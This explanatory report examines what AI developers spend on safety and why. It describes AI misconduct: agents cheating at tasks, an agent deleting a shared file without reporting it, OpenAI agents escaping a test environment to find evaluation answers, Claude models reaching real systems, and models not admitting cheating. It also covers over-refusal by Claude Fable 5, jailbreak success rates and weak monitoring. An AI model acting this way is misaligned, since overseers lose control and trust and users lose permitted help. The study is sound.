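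Anthropic has also released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The company lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which has a more limited release.

Outside tests of Fable 5 show how much such safeguards can reduce a model's usefulness. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, it refused about 35%. It classed science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through.

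These refusals come from safeguards that Anthropic added for a few dangerous fields, so they are weak evidence of how much ordinary harmlessness data reduces a model's usefulness. But a biologist who uses Fable 5 loses far more than one would expect from Meta's figure of 0.05%, and a developer that skipped the safeguards could sell that biologist a more useful product.

### xAI's staff and its labelling rules

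The most detailed real case is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Elon Musk founded xAI, and his rocket company SpaceX has since bought it. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI.

Two people said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. A small group of senior staff looked after product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

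xAI did pay for labelling. Its human data team oversaw hundreds of labellers, whom the company calls "AI tutors". In spring 2025 it asked members of the team to sign a waiver agreeing to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", which it warned might traumatise them. A human resources note later told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

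xAI also changed its labelling instructions. Three people said xAI had at first told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 xAI had dropped that rule, and one person working on the image generator heard that it was fine to label AI-made nude images. Since the spring, the same person had often seen users ask Grok to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

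Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters were poorly suited to stopping this because they typically found child abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known illegal images, and a newly edited picture would have no match. Two people said X's safety teams also had trouble working out which xAI team to contact.

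In December xAI built its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and many users asked Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

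### The estimate of three million images

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the images that Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it then scaled this share up to all of Grok's images on X in the period, about 4.6 million:

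12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

CCDH used the same method to estimate that about 23,000 of the images were sexualised pictures of children, from 101 in the sample.

Sampling error has little effect on the larger number. With a random sample of 20,000, the true share should be within about 0.7 percentage points of 65%, or roughly 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images, and with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

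Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more. If it caught every sexualised image but also flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the true share would be 63% and the total would still be about 2.9 million. But if it wrongly classed one image in a thousand as showing a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors.

CCDH's definition of a sexualized image included any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH didn't look at what users had asked for, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of people who don't exist. The three million estimate is therefore not a count of victims, or of images made without the subject's consent.

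Two other counts give lower shares, partly because they measured different things. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 images, checked some by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, which comes to about 43% of all the images. The exact total is uncertain, but all three counts either put it in the millions or imply that such images were a very large part of Grok's output.

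### xAI's reply and the Kim lawsuit

Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok, and that it refuses to produce anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes has unexpected results, and that the company then fixes the bug immediately. According to *Media report* (Knobloch), X called the incidents "isolated cases" and said it had fixed the failure behind them. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot may have written the post, so it is poor evidence of what the company believed.

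On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. When the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested Grok on 15 January, it could still get such images relatively easily with a free account. The group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaks, so an ordinary red team should have been able to find the same failures before the launch.

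xAI gave a fuller account of its child-safety work that April, in a letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman. In it Fernández (2026), who handles the company's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that xAI had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. It had sent over 135,000 reports to the US clearing house for such cases in 2025, and over 127,000 more by 22 April 2026. That is about three times as many per day. The increase could mean that xAI was detecting more of the abuse, that there was more of it, or both. Fernández also described investment in preventing misuse, but not what testing the company had done before it put the editing tools into X.

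Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in a California court in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was not prioritizing safety, and that the firing came in September 2025, before he could present his concerns to the company's leaders. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) adds that his alleged warnings covered discrimination and information about weapons. These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, and they don't appear to concern image editing in particular.

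### How much the missing work explains

xAI had decided that it wanted sexual content, so the images cannot be attributed only to a shortage of safety staff. Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to it. In summer 2025 xAI released a flirtatious AI companion, and in August it added what TechSpot describes as a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images.

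Labellers trained Grok according to those decisions. In Coyne's terms, their labels extended the developer's judgement, which had changed. Under the rules of summer 2025, more labelling might simply have made Grok better at producing sexual images.

xAI may already have had the information that red-teaming would have provided. X's safety staff had warned repeatedly, and months earlier an employee had seen Grok comply with requests to undress people. xAI seems more likely to have ignored a known problem than to have never looked for it. A larger safety team might have had more influence, but the existing one dealt mainly with dangers such as cyberweapons.

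xAI may also have left out a cheaper precaution. Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports an allegation that the company, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data. If so, the image generator learned to make such pictures before any labeller judged its work.

Grok's product design increased the harm. Other tools could already produce sexualised fakes, but Grok needed only a short public request and showed the results to a mass audience. The number of images fell after 8 January because of a limit on who could use the feature, which required no new labels.

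The case is still good evidence that a company can release a popular product with very little safety work, and that the harm to other people can be quick and large. xAI gained users in the short run, with daily downloads of Grok 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Afterwards the company advertised new safety jobs, including one to build models that detect abuse and threats to children.

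### Less time to test

Other developers have kept their testing but shortened it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. In July 2026 testers also told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks.

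A shorter test finds less if nothing else changes, but automation can sometimes make up the difference. A team that makes 200 attempts a day at an attack that works once in 1,000 tries has a 45% chance of finding the failure in three days. Software that makes 2,000 attempts a day would almost certainly find it in the same time. OpenAI's reply is therefore reasonable for known kinds of attack. It is less convincing when testers need time to understand a system, as in AISI's three months of testing before GPT-5's release.

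A limited test can also leave the main question unanswered. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran what it called a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested could complete, and METR could not set a limit. It instead relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

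METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to address this, and did not blame the testing schedule. Developing tasks takes time between releases as well as before them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short, access is limited and tests are expensive because developers give outsiders access voluntarily. Testers therefore have to "stay on their good side", which presumably makes it harder to demand more testing time.

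There is no well-documented case in which a shortened test clearly let through a failure that a longer one would have caught. Proving this would require knowing what the testers would have tried next. Extra days of testing might not have helped with the GPT-4o update, because none of the tests that could have delayed its launch measured flattery.

### Tests of DeepSeek's models

Outsiders can't see how much safety work most developers do, but they can attack the finished models and compare the results. Many tested R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, this way. That month, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful requests from a public test set, and R1 complied with all of them. In September, the US government's CAISI reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious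 requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

These results show that R1 was easy to misuse, but not that DeepSeek skipped the work. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a final stage of reinforcement learning for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Cisco's other results also make it harder to attribute R1's failures to skipped work. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96% of the same requests, although Meta had collected a great deal of safety data for its earlier Llama models. OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26%.

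CAISI is also part of a government that regards China as its main rival in AI, so its choice of models and its emphasis deserve some caution. But its figures broadly agree with Cisco's. In both tests, the attack success rate could be the same whether a developer bought no safety data, bought bad data, or bought good data that didn't cover jailbreaks.

### Gray Swan's tracker

A newer source, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers many more models. It launched in December 2026 and publishes results from 17 safety tests. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and takes attacks from its public red-teaming contests. In the November contest, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

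The test that drew most attention when the tracker launched measured how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

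The table gives results from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
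| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish a lot about their safety work, took the first seven places. Grok came second to last of the 20 models. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests the table isn't simply a ranking of how much each company spends on safety. The developer's wealth or general attitude can't alone explain such different results from one company. Google may have trained the newer models more carefully, or may put less safety work into its Flash models.

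Cheating also depends on parts of training that have little to do with preference labels or red-teaming. If a developer rewards a model for passing automatic checks that have loopholes, the model can learn to exploit them. The developer could reduce cheating by writing better checks, without hiring any labellers.

The differences on misuse are smaller, at least among the newest models. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Judging what the extra work was worth would also require knowing how many labels each developer bought, how many hours its red team worked and what it did with the findings, which Gray Swan can't measure from outside.

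### Failures at developers that test heavily

OpenAI, whose models did best on Gray Swan's test of cheating, was also responsible for one of the most serious incidents of 2026. In July, a group of its agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation so they could cheat on it.

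Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The same partner had built all four evaluations and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

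In both companies' cases, testing led to the harm. A developer that never tested its models for hacking skill would not have had these particular accidents, though it might have released a model with the same tendencies. Anthropic's models were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that its released models have, as is usual in such tests. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how the models behave without those safeguards, and of how carefully people set up the tests, than of how well customers are protected.

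Anthropic's search also shows how easily a developer can miss a failure in its own records. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Few organisations have that many records or the means to search them. A count of disclosed incidents makes careful developers look worse than careless ones, because a company that doesn't look for incidents, or doesn't publish them, adds nothing to the count. For the same reason, a developer's clean record is weak evidence that its models are safe.

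Tests by others suggest the underlying behaviour is common. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Safeguards can also fail for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went undetected for eleven months. As a result, the company revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

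METR reviewed that second estimate in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

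Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic's own argument is similar in one respect, however. Its *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. If a model had a severe, general misalignment that nobody had noticed, the company thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

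The protection that comes from models' limited ability disappears as they improve. Anthropic gave METR much more access for a companion review, published in November, of the danger that AI could take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

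## Who can afford to make a model safe

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot about their safety work, and they are also among the richest AI developers. One likely reason is that much of the work has a fixed cost. The labels that teach a model to decline a request for a bomb recipe cost the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, so a large developer can spread that cost over far more revenue.

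### A $5 million programme

Suppose a sound safety programme costs $5 million, the price of ten typical labelling contracts. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for three developers and adds a hypothetical university group with $1 million to spend.

| Developer and period | Spending | Revenue | Programme as share of spending | Programme as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% |
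| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $314 million | $53 million | 1.6% | 9% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | $27 million | 1.6% | 19% |
| University group, one year | $1 million | None | 500% | – |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, cover less than a full year, which makes the burden on them look heavier than it is. If they had kept spending at the same rate for a full year, the programme would have taken 1.2% of MiniMax's spending and 0.8% of Z.ai's, which is still 15 to 23 times Anthropic's share. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its own projections, and the company has since grown so much that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was nearly four times the 2025 total.

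Even so, MiniMax and Z.ai could afford the programme. Computing costs more than everything else combined at all three companies, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. The $5 million is 3.5% of what MiniMax spent on computing for research and development, so the company could pay for it by running slightly fewer experiments, an option the university group doesn't have.

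Fixed costs also affect how much safety a developer will choose to buy. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, become rarer as developers train on more safety data, with diminishing returns. In a simplified version, *Q* is the number of times people use the model, *n* the number of safety examples, *k* the price of each example, and *b*/*n*^β the expected cost of accidents per use. The developer wants to minimise

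*Q* × *b* / *n*^β + *k* × *n*

The cheapest choice is *n* = (β × *b* × *Q* / *k*)^(1/(1+β)). If β is 0.5, a developer whose model gets 100 times as much use will buy about 22 times as much safety data. Per use, it will spend about a fifth as much as the smaller developer and have about a fifth as many accidents. A large developer can therefore have the safer model without caring more about safety. The calculation assumes that accidents cost the developer money, and Tsoy does not model catastrophic risks.

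Some costs grow with the size of the business. If a new model would add 10% to revenue, a week's delay costs any developer about 0.2% of a year's sales. Over-refusal also costs a share of sales, and a classifier that runs on every conversation costs more as the number of conversations grows. The fixed-cost argument applies mainly to labels, red-teaming and the engineers who support them.

Epoch AI suggests that a company behind the leaders can also save money by seeing which methods work and skipping much of the costly experimentation. This should apply to safety too, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have published methods that a smaller developer can reuse, but how much it saves is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that high fixed costs tend to discourage safety investment, but acknowledged that direct studies of the AI market were lacking.

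### Vendors, experts and languages

A small developer with the money may still struggle to buy good data. Lambert says access to data vendors depends on relationships, because vendors have a limited supply of labour and favour customers with big budgets and well-known brands. In an earlier article for Interconnects, he compared getting access to getting the newest Nvidia chips and warned that newcomers might wait a long time for data. New vendors can take the customers that Scale AI turns away, but a first-time buyer can't easily tell which of these vendors are good.

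A typical contract would also use up half the university group's annual budget, and few organisations have the staff to make full use of the data. Hugging Face's first purchase of preference data, for example, barely improved its model.

Small developers could share the cost if buyers published their data, but contracts often forbid publishing it. As a result, very few open models come with both their human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Lambert's best examples are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA.

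People who can test for biological or cyber harm are even scarcer, and some of the knowledge they need is secret. Money helps, but small groups don't have nearly enough. At the prices Axios reported, 20 unpublished software flaws for a hacking test would cost at least the university group's whole budget.

Labellers and testers are also hard to find in many languages. The French government built a public voting site, which *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes as a response to the shortage of French preference data. French made up only 0.16% of Llama 2's training text and 1.5% of the conversations in a large public collection from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site then names the models. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes from unpaid visitors.

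This is an impressive amount of data, but the French government could promote the site through schools and universities, whereas a startup serving a small language community would struggle to attract 300,000 visitors. The project has begun adapting the site to other languages, with Danish data due first.

### What free data leaves out

Developers that can't afford to buy comparisons can download existing ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that anyone may use, including for commercial products. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and at least three of them judged each comparison. At three labels per comparison, the dataset would contain about 121,000 labels, which would cost $600,000 to $2.4 million at Lambert's figure of $5 to $20 each.

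However, NVIDIA filtered potentially unsafe requests and answers out of the dataset, including profanity and anything harmful or illegal. A developer that used only this dataset would teach its model what a good answer looks like, but not which requests to decline. OpenAI made much the same omission with InstructGPT.

The data has other limits. The answers come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and labels become less useful as a developer's own model changes. About a fifth of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but Indonesian, for example, has only about 170. NVIDIA discarded outlying judgements and dropped comparisons on which people strongly disagreed, which partly explains the labellers' high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89).

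Anthropic's HH-RLHF data from 2022 covers harmful requests, and companies may use it. But it is only in English, and Wang and colleagues rate its quality as poor, partly because relatively weak models wrote the answers. Other public datasets use labels from GPT-4. Those labels can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, which was right 86% of the time on one standard test. OpenAI's terms can also restrict commercial use of the data.

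Similar restrictions apply to the French votes. The government publishes them freely, but developers may not train on answers from proprietary models or from some open-weight ones. They can still have their own model answer the public's requests, though they would then need new labels.

AI feedback can fill part of the gap cheaply, but the model giving it will miss failures it can't recognise, and a small team may have nobody qualified to check its decisions on dangerous subjects. Such a team can't run automated red-teaming on the scale of GPT-Red.

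### Copying a safer model

AI developers commonly use "distillation" to mean training one model, the student, to imitate the answers that a strong model, the teacher, gives to a large number of requests. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models. A small developer could distil a careful company's model and hope to copy its good behaviour along with its ability.

A careful company may object that competitors can copy its work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics, which avoided the cost of labelling. Copying can help a developer catch up, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)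 tentatively estimates that it may cut the computing a follower needs severalfold.

Anthropic argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells the model its rivals were copying, but other research supports part of the claim.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already had safety training and trained each to imitate a larger model from the same family. The training examples were all harmless tasks, formatted as chats. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 12% to 40% for the small Llama model and from 18% to 31% for the small Qwen model.

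Formatting the same examples as plain text did less damage. The Qwen student's rate hardly changed, and the Llama student's rose to 30%. Training the models on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, also weakened their safety in several cases, so copying a teacher isn't the only cause. Small developers should therefore repeat their safety tests after any further training, even if the data looks harmless.

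Copying a model can also pass on both good and bad behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models trained to copy a reasoning model produced stereotypes on 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-trained models, but were much less likely to reveal private information.

A developer can instead deliberately copy safety behaviour from another model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, gave a teacher model a set of safety rules with each request and had it write out its reasoning before answering. They then trained student models to produce the same reasoning without seeing the rules. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students weren't reliably safer. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a very weak teacher with 1.5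 billion parameters.

The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many students that had failed on a single try gave safe answers more than half the time. Choosing the answer for which the student's internal state least resembled that of the same model before the training cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average. However, generating eight answers to every request makes the model far more expensive to run.

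Some methods do better. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the student learned safer behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but it did not learn to over-refuse. But *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that training on safety examples written by another model weakened the student's reasoning somewhat, even when the two models were about the same size.

Small developers may also copy hidden traits when they train on another model's outputs. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which student models acquired a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. Reading the training examples would not have revealed the traits.

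Even a perfect copy would reproduce only the model's behaviour. A large developer also runs classifiers, watches for suspicious accounts and bans them, and keeps its red team's private findings for use on the next model. The student model's developer would have to do all of this itself.

A model trained on another model's outputs may occasionally become safer by accident, because the other model refused some requests. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training may explain why K3 did much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Fable's safeguards block much cybersecurity work, so its outputs would have contained few examples for K3 to learn from. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 could have been weak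 at hacking for other reasons.

### Removing the material instead

Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by cutting cyber-related data from its training text and reinforcement learning environments. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts.

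The cuts had a modest effect compared with the model's overall progress. K3 had scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The score rose by 48 points with the cuts and would have risen by 57 without them, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain.

One explanation is that a good programmer can work out a lot about attacking software without studying attacks. Another may be timing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so it presumably started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Removing the material from the start might have worked better.

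K3.1 Pro still codes very well. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing it with the version without the cuts would better show how much they reduced its ordinary coding skill.

This approach is attractive to a developer with little money because it needs software to find the unwanted material and some staff to check the results, but no large team of labellers. It works best where the danger depends on specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon. It would do little about flattery or bad medical advice, and a developer can't remove everything a swindler might find useful without also removing ordinary persuasive writing.

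Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard depends on what others have released. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7% and that the best closed models were ahead of K3.1 Pro. If rivals keep publishing stronger models, Moonshot could release a far more dangerous model next year and still meet the same standard.

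### Developers that could pay and don't

xAI had the money for a large safety team, yet for most of 2025 its team had two or three people. Ability to pay sets a limit on the work, but a developer can stop well short of it.

A newcomer may also face less pressure to do safety work. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market with an established company and a new one. Each decides how much of its training data to label for performance and how much for safety, and the two goals partly conflict. Unsafe behaviour would do more damage to the established company's reputation, so that company has to meet a stricter safety standard and gives up some performance.

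The newcomer can then match that performance with limited data, even if its rival has unlimited data. It needs much more data as the two safety standards get closer. In a setting based on language models, halving the gap between them multiplies the data it needs by about eight or more.

This is a simple mathematical model based on linear regression, so the exact multiples don't apply to real companies. But it suggests that although safety work may be relatively expensive for small developers, some can compete partly because customers and regulators expect less of it from them. Laws that apply only to developers above a certain size would have a similar effect.

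### Who pays when the weights are public

Other people can cheaply remove the safety training from an open-weight model, and CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, reports that altered models had almost no guardrails. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gets less safety for the money it spends on this training.

Suppose a $5 million programme would prevent $40 million of harm if everybody used the model as released, and the developer would bear a fifth of any harm through lost customers and reputational damage. A developer that keeps its model closed saves $8 million, so the programme pays for itself. If the weights are public and half of the harm comes from people who alter the model first, the programme prevents only $20 million. The developer then saves $4 million and loses money on the programme, even though it prevents harm worth four times its cost.

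A closed developer can also recover some of the cost by charging more for a safer model. In Tsoy's analysis, the developer bargains over an access fee with the businesses that use its model. It may still invest too little, because the fee doesn't capture all the value its safety work creates. Tsoy doesn't analyse open weights, but a developer that collects no fee from people running their own copies has even less reason to invest.

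Some of those businesses will pay for safety training themselves. Tsoy found that competition generally leads them to invest more than would maximise their industry's profits. This helps their customers but can be wasteful. If 20 companies each spend $500,000 on much the same safety training for the same open-weight model, they spend $10 million on work the developer could have done once for $500,000. Not all of this work is duplicated, since each company's own data may suit its product better.

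The developer's training is still useful against accidents, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no reason to remove its caution first. Training against deliberate misuse loses much more of its value, because the people it is meant to stop have a reason to alter the model. A developer of open-weight models might therefore sensibly spend its safety budget on ordinary failures, and deal with the worst misuse by removing dangerous material, as Moonshot tried to do, or by not publishing the weights.

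The case for red-teaming before release is arguably stronger for open-weight models, because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can still fix a flaw that its red team finds after launch. AISI has called the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. A red team would need to find out what the model can do once its refusals are removed, as well as how easily users can get it to misbehave.

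Open weights also help people who want to make models safer. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The university group in the example could start from an open-weight model that a richer developer has already trained to refuse dangerous requests, and spend its $1 million on a neglected language or a better test. If large developers stopped paying for safety training on the models they publish, groups like this would find it very hard to replace.

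## What pushes developers to do the work or skip it

A developer that can afford preference labelling and red-teaming still has to decide whether they are worth the money. Much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people, so skipping the work can make sense for the developer even when it is bad for everyone else.

### When skipping pays

Let *C* be the cost of the work and *D* the cost to the developer of the delay it causes. Let *L* be the expected loss that the work would prevent, counting harm to everyone, and *f* the fraction of it that the developer would bear itself, through lost customers, damages and fines. A developer that cares only about profit gains by skipping the work when

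*C* + *D* > *f* × *L*

Society loses by that decision when

*C* + *D* < *L*

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost $2 billion in all, and red-teaming and repairs would cut that chance to 4%. The work would then prevent an expected loss of $120 million. If the developer would bear 15% of that loss, its share would be $18 million. The work costs $5 million and the delay another $35 million. Skipping the work therefore saves the developer $40 million and adds $18 million to its expected losses, for a net gain of $22 million. Society as a whole, including the developer, is $80 million worse off in expectation.

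If the work caused no delay, it would cost $5 million and easily pay for itself. With the delay, the developer would do the work only if it bore more than a third of the harm. The $80 million is also approximate, because some of the sales lost through delay go to a rival, which hurts the developer but not society, while customers who wait for a better model also lose something.

Even full legal liability wouldn't give developers enough incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost more than it could pay. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion of harm is an expected loss of $1 billion. But a company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so its owners' expected loss is only $20 million.

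The developer also has to estimate *L*, and red-teaming is one of the main ways to do that. A developer that hasn't looked for failures may honestly believe the work isn't worth paying for.

Developers also have motives besides profit. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI, note that the people who run, fund and work for AI companies care about how their products affect others. They treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

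### What rivals do to the decision

The inequality takes the cost of delay as given, but that cost depends on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

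In the model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

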